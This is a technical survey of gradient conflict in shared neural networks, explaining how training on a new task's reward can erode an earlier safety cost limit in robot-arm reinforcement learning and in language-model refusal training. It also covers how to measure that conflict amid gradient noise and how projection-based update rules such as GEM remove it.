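# Gradient conflict between new-task rewards and old safety costs in shared networks

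## How a new task's reward can push a shared network away from an old safety limit

Gradient conflict occurs when a small change to a neural network's parameters improves one objective but worsens another. This matters for safety when the network is trained on one objective after the other. Suppose engineers train a network to control a robot arm that sorts parts without hitting anything, and later train the same network to open drawers. The drawer training changes weights that also steer the arm around obstacles, so the arm may start hitting things again when it goes back to sorting, even though nobody has relaxed the rule against collisions.

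### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in a given state, which for a robot arm consists of the positions of its joints and the objects around it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. This objective alone does not prevent the arm from knocking over objects on the shortest route.

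One could subtract a penalty for each collision, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward by running in a wide circle and incurred cost by leaving a safe zone. The robot pursued reward at enormous cost when the penalty coefficient was 1, but when it was 5, the robot kept costs down and never learned to earn reward.

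A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two signals apart. Besides the reward it has a cost, which counts unsafe events (say, 1 for every time step in contact with an obstacle), and a cost limit, the largest expected total cost that the designer allows. Write $J_R(\theta)$ for the expected total reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, $J_C(\theta)$ for its expected total cost, and $\ell$ for the limit. The problem is then

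$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le \ell .$$

The slack is $\ell - J_C(\theta)$, the amount the expected cost can rise before it reaches the limit. With a limit of 25 and an expected cost of 20, the slack is 5. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy that averages 20 still meets it even if an occasional episode has a cost of 60.

When the policy is a neural network, training adjusts $\theta$ using the policy gradient. The algorithm runs the current policy, records what happens, and uses those records to estimate the direction in parameter space along which $J_R$ rises fastest. In effect, the update makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than usual for that state. The same records can be used to estimate the gradient of $J_C$ by replacing reward with cost. Both estimates rely on data that the current policy has just produced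 in the current environment, which becomes a problem once the environment changes.

### What a shared layer does

A policy can be a table with a separate row of action probabilities for every state. If sorting and drawer-opening never use the same row, drawer training changes only the drawer rows, so the arm's collision rate while sorting stays the same however long the new training lasts. The gradient of the new reward is zero in every coordinate where the gradient of the old cost is nonzero, so their inner product is zero.

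A network layer has no such rows. Take a linear layer with weights $W$, and let later training change the weights by $\Delta W$. On an old-task input $x_{\text{old}}$ the output becomes $W x_{\text{old}} + \Delta W x_{\text{old}}$. The added term has a name, the interference activation, in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), and the old behaviour survives intact at that layer only if it is zero. For a single gradient step on one new-task input, $\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,x_{\text{new}}^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ the error signal at the layer's output. Multiplying out,

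$$\Delta W x_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(x_{\text{new}}^\top x_{\text{old}})\,\delta ,$$

so the old output moves in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs. For the arm that overlap is large: the joints and the gripper are the same, and the obstacles may well be too.

Overlap does no harm by itself. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* that weight sharing increases the potential for transfer between tasks as well as interference. For example, weights that bend the arm's path around an obstacle can serve both tasks. Störk (2026) shows in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* that, in a simplified case where only a final linear layer trains on fixed features, a weight change leaves the old loss unchanged if and only if it lies entirely in feature directions that the old task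 never activates. If a new task needs different outputs along a direction both tasks use, it cannot reach its optimum without increasing the old task's loss.

### The first-order effect of a step

Let $g_{\text{new}} = \nabla J_R^{\text{new}}(\theta)$ be the direction that raises the new task's reward fastest, and let $g_{\text{cost}} = -\nabla J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be the direction that lowers the old cost fastest. The minus sign makes both arrows point towards improvement. For a small step $d$ in parameter space, a first-order expansion gives

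$$J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta + d) \approx J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta) + \nabla J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta)^\top d = J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta) - g_{\text{cost}}^\top d .$$

The step changes the old cost by minus its inner product with $g_{\text{cost}}$. Plain training on the new task sets $d = \eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the old cost by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}}$. If the inner product is negative, the old cost rises, and that is the definition of gradient conflict. If it is positive, the new training lowers the old cost for free. (Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients turns the inner product into the cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1.)

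A toy case with two parameters shows that gradients can conflict without the policy violating the limit. Let $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (1, 5)$. Their inner product is $3 - 5 = -2$, so a step of size 0.1 along $g_{\text{new}}$ raises the old cost by 0.2. With a slack of 5, the policy would reach the limit after 25 such steps if neither gradient changed. To first order, a step $d$ respects the limit as long as $-g_{\text{cost}}^\top d$ does not exceed the slack.

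Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed, imposes this same inequality at every update, but on the current task's cost. Their notation uses the opposite signs. The vector $b$ is the gradient of the cost, so it equals $-g_{\text{cost}}$, and $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, so it equals minus the slack. Signs are easy to get wrong when comparing papers. Riemer and colleagues define interference as a negative inner product between the gradients of two losses, which agrees with the definition above because the two minus signs cancel. The inner product of a reward gradient and a raw cost gradient is positive when the two conflict.

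$g_{\text{cost}}$ can be large enough to matter if the first round of training ended with the arm at its limit because exceeding it would have earned more reward. At the exact optimum, the old reward gradient is then a positive multiple of the cost gradient, so $g_{\text{cost}}$ points directly against the old reward gradient. A new task whose reward pulls the parameters in the same direction as the old reward will therefore start out in conflict with the old cost limit. This means that similar tasks can conflict most with the limit, even though they may seem the safest. For example, if moving fast increased reward on the sorting task and also does so on the drawers, the new gradient again pushes the arm toward exceeding the limit.

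An arm that never collides is in a different position. Its cost is at the minimum of zero, so the cost gradient vanishes (assuming the cost varies smoothly with the parameters) and there is no first-order conflict to find. That does not make it safe from later training. Störk writes the full change in an old loss $L$ after a displacement $\Delta$ as

$$\Delta L = \nabla L^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \bar H \Delta ,$$

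where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new, with more weight on the early part. This is Taylor's theorem with its remainder, so it holds whatever one makes of the rest of a single-author preprint. At a stationary point the first term is zero and all of the forgetting sits in the curvature. The inner product describes the next small step, and a long run of training may end somewhere that no single inner product foretold.

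### One task, many tasks at once, tasks in sequence

Reward and cost can conflict within a single task. The arm sorts faster if it takes shortcuts, but shortcuts cause collisions. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case with a method that checks the angle between the reward gradient and the direction that reduces cost, and uses a different update when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. There is only one environment, so the batch collected with the current policy at each iteration is enough to estimate both gradients and the current slack.

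Gradients can also conflict when one network trains on several tasks together. Each round of training uses data from every task, so an algorithm can compare the current gradients of all the objectives before updating the network. Gradient surgery, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another, was developed for this setting and inspired Gu and colleagues.

Both of those settings assume that the agent keeps visiting every task, but in sequential training it no longer visits the earlier ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. While the agent learns the current task, its reward on every earlier task must stay within a tolerance of what it once achieved there, and its cost must stay under the limit on the current task and all earlier ones. An old cost limit that must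 continue to hold is a retained constraint. If engineers run CPO on the drawers, it estimates its cost gradient and slack from trajectories collected there. The update therefore constrains collisions during drawer-opening but does not include the expected cost of sorting, which could rise far over the limit without the algorithm detecting it.

Saved data from the old task help only in part, because they record what an earlier policy did rather than what the current policy would do. Estimating one policy's cost from another's behaviour is off-policy evaluation, which Achiam and colleagues describe as challenging and designed CPO to avoid. Obtaining $g_{\text{cost}}$ during sequential training therefore requires keeping the old environment available, relying on old records, or storing some approximation of what mattered for the old task. Most remedies for gradient conflict come from single-task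 or joint training, where this problem did not arise.

### The coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues built a benchmark, Safe Continual World, that resembles the example of the arm. A simulated robot arm learns to close a faucet, then push a button, then close a drawer, and then repeats the sequence once, with 2 million time steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it is on its side, and the limit for the safe algorithms was 25 throughout.

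CPO's cost spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned. The definition of safety had not changed at either point, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward signal changes.

The second spike is better evidence of forgetting than the first. At the first switch, the arm had never trained on the button task, and the cost was measured on that task. Some of the spike may have been there before the new reward had produced a single update, because the arm was reaching through unfamiliar positions. That part would be a failure to generalise rather than forgetting. By the second spike, the arm had trained on the button under the same limit and then spent 4 million steps on the drawer and the faucet. When it returned to the button, it tipped the mug more than it should. This looks like constraint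 erosion, which is a rise in an old cost through later training.

Coursey and colleagues measured no gradients, so their results do not show that gradient conflict was the cause. The parameters could have drifted far through steps that each had almost no first-order effect on the button task's cost. CPO also relies on learned estimates of future cost. Just after a task switch, those estimates still reflect the previous task, so CPO's first few updates could be poor even if the policy had forgotten little.

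The comparison with a second algorithm, Safe EWC, is less conclusive than it seems. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward and penalises changes to weights that mattered on earlier tasks, and it showed no such spike. But it completed its tasks only 14% of the time, against 85% for CPO, so the arm seldom got past the mug and had few chances to tip it. The limit may also have been stricter than intended. Coursey and colleagues justify it as a tolerable tilt of 25 degrees, but a CMDP limit applies to a total, and a total of 25 over a 500-step episode would allow an average tilt of 0.05 degrees.

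Training on a new task does not always erode an old safety limit. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, trained simulated running robots that lost and regained their legs under a fixed speed limit. With CPO, the robots kept costs low throughout but forgot how to run. When the cheetah-like robot returned to its undamaged body, it earned on average 46.6% less reward than it previously had with that body. A speed limit is a lenient test of memory because a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot exceed it, whereas a clumsy arm near a mug of coffee can still violate its safety limit.

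### Refusal training as the old cost

A similar situation arises in language models when a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and someone later fine-tunes the same weights on another task, such as writing code. Refusal training corresponds to the old cost, and fine-tuning corresponds to the new reward. Erosion means the model refuses fewer harmful requests than before. The same inner product also applies here. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) uses the dot product of two tasks' loss gradients to quantify interference in a shared encoder that learns tasks one after another without access to earlier data. The paper covers forgetting in general rather than refusals, and each of its tasks has its own output head. A chat model shares more of its network across tasks, since it produces both refusals and code from the same final layer.

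The comparison is inexact in places. Refusal training lowers a supervised loss on example conversations. This loss has no cost limit and so no slack, meaning no set amount by which a later user may let it rise. A developer can set a ceiling on the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, but this is an external test, and training did not follow the gradient of that rate. The loss can rise somewhat before the model answers any request it used to refuse. And if refusal training ran close to convergence, its gradient is small, so the model is more like the arm that never collides than the arm pressed against its limit.

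The language model is easier to handle in one respect, because its refusal examples are a fixed file. Anyone who has the file can recompute $g_{\text{cost}}$ at any point during fine-tuning without running an old environment. However, someone who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes them at home may not have the file.

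## Measuring gradient conflict and reading the number

Training on the new task produces $g_{\text{new}}$ at every update, so most of the work and error in measuring gradient conflict come from estimating $g_{\text{cost}}$ at the same parameters.

### Which parameters to include

The measurement should cover every parameter that the new training can change and that the old cost depends on. This excludes an output head that serves only one task. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks and gave each task its own head, so the newest head had no effect on earlier tasks. Including such a head doesn't change the inner product, because $g_{\text{cost}}$ is zero there, but it lengthens $g_{\text{new}}$ and so moves the cosine toward zero. For example, $g_{\text{new}} = (3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (1,5)$ have a cosine of -0.12.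 Adding a head in which the new gradient has length 9 changes the cosine to -0.04, although a step along $g_{\text{new}}$ still raises the old cost by the same amount.

Developers often fine-tune a language model by freezing its weights and training small added matrices, called low-rank adapters. The measurement should then include only the adapters' gradients.

Unlike cosines, inner products add up across layers, so recording them layer by layer takes almost no extra computation and shows where the conflict is. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) found that conflicts behave differently from layer to layer, so one figure for the whole network can hide these differences.

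In reinforcement learning, the same network may also learn to predict future reward. The measurement should exclude the gradient of that prediction error, partly because including it makes the policy's gradient estimates look more accurate than they are. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compares gradient estimates from PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with a reference computed from 10 million samples. The estimates were much less accurate for the policy's part of the loss than for the prediction part.

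Some papers use "conflict" for a different inner product. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) take gradients with respect to the robot's action and weight them by the spread of the policy's actions. The result shows whether changing the action to increase reward would also increase cost in one state. It doesn't involve network parameters, so it cannot show that learning to open drawers changed how the arm sorts.

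### Where the old cost gradient comes from

The most faithful estimate comes from running the current policy on the old task again. After $N$ episodes, and leaving out discounting, the usual estimator is

$$\hat g_{\text{cost}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\bigl(C_{i,t}-b(s_{i,t})\bigr),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $C_{i,t}$ is the cost that episode $i$ incurs from step $t$ onwards, and $b$ is a baseline, a guess at that cost from the state alone. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average. Each measurement costs $N$ episodes, and on a physical robot it also costs real collisions. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy.

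Engineers who can no longer run the old task can still check for conflict if they kept some of its data. Wołczyk and colleagues tested one such method, A-GEM, which checks at every update whether the new gradient has a negative inner product with a gradient from stored samples. They kept 10,000 samples per task and drew 128 for each check, and training took 1.47 times as long as plain fine-tuning. By the end of the sequence, the success rate on a task had still fallen by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.73 for plain fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that replay methods do badly here because these methods also constrain the critic, the network that predicts future reward. A batch of 128 samples is also very small for judging the sign of an inner product.

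Stored samples are biased because an earlier policy collected them, and storing more of them does not remove this bias. Weighting each sample by how probable its action is under the current policy relative to the earlier one corrects for the choice of action, but not for which states the earlier policy reached. If the arm now swings over a shelf that it used to avoid, the stored samples include no states over the shelf. A learned estimate of future cost can fill such gaps, but Li and colleagues point out that off-policy training tends to make this estimate too low.

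Saving $g_{\text{cost}}$ once, at the end of the old training, takes even less compute. It requires storing one vector the size of the network, but no old data. However, the saved vector becomes outdated as the parameters change. After they have moved by $\Delta$, the true gradient is roughly $g_{\text{cost}} - H\Delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old cost. For the arm that never collided, the saved vector is zero, so every later inner product with it is also zero, however far the weights move.

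For a language model, one forward and backward pass over the whole file of refusal examples gives $g_{\text{cost}}$ with no sampling error. The remaining error depends on how well those examples represent other prompts. For example, a gradient from prompts about weapons may not reflect what happens to refusals about fraud.

The cosine also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) models the gradient of each response as the sum of a direction $\mu$ shared by all tasks and a residual. Supervised fine-tuning averages over responses, so $\mu$ remains and keeps the cosine between two tasks above a positive lower bound. The reinforcement-learning methods in that analysis sample several responses to a prompt and weight each by its score relative to the group. Those weights sum to zero, so $\mu$ cancels. The same two tasks can therefore have a clearly positive cosine under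 supervised fine-tuning and a cosine near zero under these reinforcement-learning methods. If $g_{\text{cost}}$ comes from a supervised refusal loss and $g_{\text{new}}$ from reinforcement learning, $\mu$ lengthens only $g_{\text{cost}}$ and pulls the cosine towards zero.

### Inner product, cosine and share

The inner product times the step size is in units of cost, so an engineer can compare it with the slack. However, it depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward doubles $g_{\text{new}}$ and therefore the inner product. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of either gradient, so it can be compared across tasks and networks, but even at a cosine of -0.9, a gradient may be too short to matter.

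The share of conflicting steps is the fraction of updates at which the inner product is negative. Royer and colleagues computed a version of it for joint training, with equal weights, on several tasks or image domains. They reported the percentage of gradient pairs in each epoch that had a strictly negative cosine. On DomainNet, a set of images in six visual styles, changing the batch size produced about six times as much variance in this percentage as changing the width of the network. The learning rate had nearly as large an effect as the batch size. Shares from runs with different settings are therefore hard to compare.

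Methods that keep a gradient for every task used so much memory that Royer and colleagues had to cut the batch on DomainNet from 512 images to 128 and accumulate four batches per update. One can check for conflict in each small batch, which is noisier, or after accumulation, which requires holding more gradients in memory at once. Measuring conflict between one new reward and one old cost takes less memory because it needs only one extra vector.

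### Noise pulls the cosine towards zero

Write the estimates as $\hat g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}} + \varepsilon$ and $\hat g_{\text{cost}} = g_{\text{cost}} + \zeta$, where the errors average to zero and come from independent samples. Multiplying out gives four terms, and the three that contain an error average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat g_{\text{new}}^\top \hat g_{\text{cost}}\bigr] = g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}} .$$

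The estimated inner product is right on average however small the batches are. The lengths are not. The squared length of $\hat g_{\text{new}}$ averages $(1+a)\,|g_{\text{new}}|^2$, where $a = \mathbb{E}|\varepsilon|^2/|g_{\text{new}}|^2$ is the ratio of noise to signal, and $b$ is the same ratio for the cost gradient. In a large network, where the noise spreads over many directions, the squared lengths stay close to these averages, so

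$$\widehat{\cos} \approx \frac{\cos}{\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}} .$$

If the true cosine is -0.5 and both ratios are 9, the denominator is 10 and the measured cosine is about -0.05. Nine times as much data brings both ratios down to 1 and the measured cosine to -0.25, even though the true cosine is unchanged.

Ratios of this size are plausible in reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning, two independent estimates of one gradient have a cosine of about $1/(1+a)$, which is 0.1 when $a$ is 9. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared repeated gradient estimates on simulated walking robots with each other and with a near-exact gradient from 10 million state-action pairs. Estimates from the usual 2,000 pairs per update correlated poorly with the near-exact gradient, and in some cases the correlation was zero or negative. Agreement got worse as training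 went on and was worst for the humanoid, the hardest task. The robots kept improving anyway, so an estimate can be good enough for learning but a poor basis for measuring conflict.

Better baselines and differentiable simulators can also reduce the noise. Ilyas and colleagues found that a baseline fitted to 5 million state-action pairs gave much steadier gradients than the agent's own learned value network. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) reports higher agreement among 30 repeated PPO estimates after a search for a better value network. In differentiable simulations of queues, *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) obtains a much higher cosine with the true gradient from one trajectory than the standard policy-gradient estimator does from many.

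An engineer can estimate $a$ and $b$ from gradients at two batch sizes. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced the method, and Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, used it in more than 400 training runs. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient from a single example, a batch of $B$ independent examples has an expected squared length of $|g|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$. Two batch sizes give two equations, with the solution

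$$|g|^2 \approx \frac{B_2|\hat g_2|^2 - B_1|\hat g_1|^2}{B_2 - B_1}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{|\hat g_1|^2 - |\hat g_2|^2}{1/B_1 - 1/B_2} .$$

If the squared length of the gradient is 10 with 1,000 examples and 2.125 with 8,000, then $|g|^2$ is 1 and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is 9,000, so the ratio $a = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/(B|g|^2)$ is 9 for the smaller batch. When several GPUs share a batch, the gradients before and after averaging across devices provide the two lengths with almost no extra computation. For a single GPU, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) offers an alternative using only a transformer's normalisation layers.

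Both estimates are noisy, and their ratio is biased even though each estimate is unbiased, so one should average each over many steps before dividing. The examples must also be independent, and successive moments in one episode are not, so in reinforcement learning $B$ should count episodes. An engineer also can't reuse the ratio from another run. Aach and colleagues found that for one language model the noise scale, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/|g|^2$, changed by nearly a factor of ten when they multiplied the learning rate by 8 and by 16. This may partly explain why Royer and colleagues found that the share of conflicts changed with the batch size and the learning rate.

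Dividing the measured cosine by the attenuation factor recovers the true cosine on average, but also enlarges its random error in the same proportion. That error can be large when the noise is concentrated in few directions. If the noise were spread evenly over a million parameters, the cosine between two pure-noise vectors would typically have a magnitude of about 0.001, so a reading of -0.05 would be unmistakable. If the noise lies mostly in 400 directions, the typical magnitude is 0.05, and a single reading of -0.05 could be chance. Repeating the measurement on fresh batches is the simplest way to check.

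Researchers often interpret these numbers without such a check. *TRINITY* (2026), a paper on selecting video highlights, describes cosines that settle near zero as a sign of negligible conflict between its three losses. Noisy gradients would produce the same curve whether or not the losses conflict. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) is more careful, attributing one difference between its cosines to noise averaging out and also reporting the inner product.

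Noise pushes the measured share of conflicting steps towards 50%, which is about what pure noise would give. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) finds that 53.8% of the cosines between report writing and the clinical side tasks are negative, and treats this as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict. With 100 independent measurements, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the excess over 50% could easily be noise. With 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the excess would be fairly good evidence of a conflict, though perhaps a slight one. Noise can also make a consistent conflict look weak. If every step truly conflicts by the same amount, but the noise in the inner product is four times as large, only about 60% of the steps will show a conflict.

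### Old and new tasks rarely share samples

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradients show how two tasks relate only if the tasks share training examples. They trained networks to predict several properties of the same molecules. For each pair of properties, they compared the cosine between the two gradients with the correlation between the measured values. In SIDER, a dataset of 1,427 drugs, every drug is labeled for all 27 kinds of side effect. Across the 351 pairs, the gradient cosines closely tracked the measured correlations ($r = 0.94$).

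Zhang and Cheng then split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them. The agreement fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. This series covers only 66 pairs and starts at 0.79, so the fall is smaller than it would seem from the main result of 0.94. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the fall to the measured correlations used for comparison, which they computed from a shrinking number of shared molecules. A panel of kinases (a family of proteins that drugs target) averaged only about 20% overlap but still reached 0.67, which they attribute to the pairs with more overlap.

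There is another possible reason for the decline. When both gradients come from the same batch of $B$ examples, their errors are no longer independent, and the inner product gains a term:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat g_1^\top \hat g_2\bigr] = g_1^\top g_2 + \frac{1}{B}\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\nabla \ell_1(x), \nabla \ell_2(x)\bigr).$$

The extra term measures whether the two losses pull the network in the same direction on the same molecule, which is close to what the correlation between the labels measures. It disappears when the two losses are computed on separate samples. Zhang and Cheng used batches of 32 and averaged over the last fifth of training, when the average gradients are often small, so this term may have dominated. If it did, the experiment shows more about whether gradients can recover correlations between labels than about whether they can detect interference.

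The true inner product $g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}}$ is a property of the two tasks, and large enough separate samples will recover it. Zhang and Cheng's conclusion that gradients from disjoint samples carry no information about how tasks relate is therefore too strong for the purpose here. This matters because the old and new tasks usually involve different states. The sorting arm moves among bins and the drawer arm among handles, so their states barely overlap, however much data is collected. The inner product still gives the first-order effect of drawer training on collisions during sorting, but it does not show whether the same things are dangerous in both tasks, since the tasks may have no situations in common.

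### A batch with no collisions

Unsafe events are rare under a well-trained policy, so the estimator can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Without a baseline, every term in $\hat g_{\text{cost}}$ is multiplied by a cost $C_{i,t}$. If no episode in the batch has a collision, these costs are all zero, and so are the estimate and the inner product. The cosine is then zero divided by zero, which many programs turn into 0 by adding a small constant to the denominator. That 0 can be misread as no conflict, even though the batch contained no information about collisions.

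If the arm collides in 1% of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no collision. The estimator remains unbiased over many batches because those with a collision produce very large gradients, but the median reading can be zero. With a baseline, the estimate from a batch without collisions is usually nonzero, but it comes entirely from the baseline's predictions.

Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem when it scores sampled responses relative to each other. If the model refuses a harmful prompt in every sample and all the refusals get the same score, every relative score is zero, and so is the gradient. A supervised refusal loss avoids this because it depends on how probable each refusal is.

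Engineers should log the number of unsafe events behind each estimate. If a batch has none, they should treat its cosine as missing but include its inner product as zero in the average, because dropping those batches would exaggerate the gradient.

### Adding up the whole path

A single inner product covers one small step, but the inner products along a whole run add up to something exact. Let $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ be the parameters during new-task training and $d_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ the update that the optimizer actually applied. The total change in the old cost is the sum of the changes at each step, and expanding each one gives

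$$J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta_T) - J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta_0) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_{\text{cost}}(\theta_t)^\top d_t \;+\; \text{step-size error} .$$

The error comes from curvature within each step. If training follows the same path in smaller steps, the error shrinks in proportion to the step size.

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ has old cost $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and starts at 0, where the cost gradient is zero. New-task training moves it to 1, so the old cost rises by 0.5. Multiplying each step by the cost gradient at its start and summing the results gives a first-order estimate of that rise. The estimate is 0 for one big step, 0.45 for ten equal steps, and 0.495 for a hundred. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step gives exactly 0.5 here. If the steps are small, an arm that starts with no conflict therefore cannot lose its limit without conflict appearing during training.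 If the old cost rises and the log shows no conflict, either the log omits conflict that occurred or the steps were too large for a first-order estimate.

The identity holds for the update $d_t$ but not for the new-task gradient $g_{\text{new}}$, because optimizers rescale gradients and mix in earlier ones. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) shows in simulation that the average cosine between update and task gradients goes to zero as optimizer noise grows. Noise in the new-task gradient is part of $d_t$ and moves the parameters, so only the noise in $g_{\text{cost}}$ is measurement error. If the estimates of $g_{\text{cost}}$ are unbiased and use fresh samples each time, their errors largely cancel in the sum.

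The share of conflicting steps does not determine whether the old cost rises or falls overall. Suppose 90 of 100 steps each lower the old cost by 0.01 and the other 10 each raise it by 0.2. Only 10% of the steps conflict, but the old cost still rises by a total of 1.1.

Measuring the old cost directly at the start and end of training takes far less compute than running the old task at every step. The sum, however, can be split by step and by layer to show where the change came from. An engineer might find, for instance, that most of the rise happened in the first thousand updates and in the last two layers.

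### Full conflict at the best policy

Suppose an engineer finds the policy with the highest new reward among all those that meet the old limit $\ell$. If the limit is active, meaning that the policy could earn more by exceeding it, $g_{\text{new}}$ points directly against $g_{\text{cost}}$, as the old reward gradient does at the old task's optimum. The proof uses the Lagrangian

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = J_R^{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta) - \ell\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

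The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints, require the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ to be zero. So $\nabla J_R^{\text{new}} = \lambda \nabla J_C^{\text{old}}$, which in the notation used here is

$$g_{\text{new}} = -\lambda\, g_{\text{cost}} .$$

When $\lambda$ is positive and $g_{\text{cost}}$ is not zero, the cosine is -1. If the gradients were not exactly opposed, some small step would raise the reward without raising the cost, so the policy would not be the best one available.

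The cosine is a poor guide to whether the limit holds, as an example with two parameters shows. Let the new reward be $-(x-2)^2 - y^2$, the old cost $x^2 + y^2$, and the limit on the cost 1. At $(0,1)$ the cost is 1, $g_{\text{new}}$ is $(4,-2)$ and $g_{\text{cost}}$ is $(0,-2)$, so the cosine is 0.45. The highest reward within the limit is at $(1,0)$. The cost there is also 1, but $g_{\text{new}}$ is $(2,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}}$ is $(-2,0)$, so the cosine is -1. If training moved along the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ from the first point to the second, the gradients would go from agreement to total conflict without the cost exceeding the limit.

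If the limit is not active, $\lambda$ is zero and $g_{\text{new}}$ vanishes at the optimum, so any cosine measured there is noise. If several limits are active, $g_{\text{new}}$ points opposite to a weighted sum of their cost gradients, so its cosine with any one of them need not be -1. If two cost gradients are at right angles and contribute equally to the sum, each cosine is -0.71.

At the best permitted policy, there is no slack left, so a plain step along $g_{\text{new}}$ would break the limit. An algorithm that respects the limit does not take that step. An engineer can therefore tell whether the constraint is holding by checking the slack and the inner product of $g_{\text{cost}}$ with the applied update $d_t$. At this policy, that product is close to zero if the algorithm is holding the limit, even though the cosine with $g_{\text{new}}$ is -1.

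## Update rules that remove or limit the conflict

Once training has both $g_{\text{new}}$ and an estimate of $g_{\text{cost}}$, it has to combine them into a single update $d$. The main rules for doing this give quite different answers, and an example with two parameters is enough to show how. Let

$$g_{\text{new}} = (4, 0), \qquad g_{\text{cost}} = (-1, 1).$$

The two gradients have an inner product of -4 and a cosine of -0.71. Ignoring the step size, the reward rises by the update's inner product with $g_{\text{new}}$, so a step along $g_{\text{new}}$ raises the reward by 16 and the cost by 4. Adding the two gradients gives $(3, 1)$, which raises the reward by 12 but still raises the cost by 2, because $g_{\text{new}}$ is nearly three times as long as $g_{\text{cost}}$.

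### Projecting the new gradient

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in sequence and kept some examples from each. Their method, GEM, lowers the new loss on condition that the loss on each old task's stored examples stays no higher than it was before the new task began. GEM enforces this one step at a time. If $g_{\text{new}}$ has no negative inner product with any old task's gradient $g_k$, GEM uses it as it is. Otherwise GEM takes the nearest vector that meets the condition:

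$$\min_d \; \tfrac12 |d - g_{\text{new}}|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k^\top d \ge 0 \;\text{ for every old task } k .$$

With a single old cost and a conflict, the solution is

$$d = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}^\top g_{\text{cost}}}{|g_{\text{cost}}|^2}\, g_{\text{cost}} .$$

In the example, the fraction is $-4/2 = -2$, so $d = (4,0) + 2(-1,1) = (2,2)$. This update is at right angles to $g_{\text{cost}}$, so it leaves the old cost unchanged to first order. The reward rises by 8, half of what it would have gained without the projection. In general, the projection keeps a share $1 - \cos^2$ of the gain, so when the cosine between the two gradients is -0.95, only about a tenth is left.

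With several old tasks the solution has the form $d = g_{\text{new}} + \sum_k v_k g_k$, where the weights $v_k \ge 0$ minimise

$$\tfrac12 \Bigl|\sum_k v_k g_k\Bigr|^2 + \sum_k v_k\, g_k^\top g_{\text{new}} .$$

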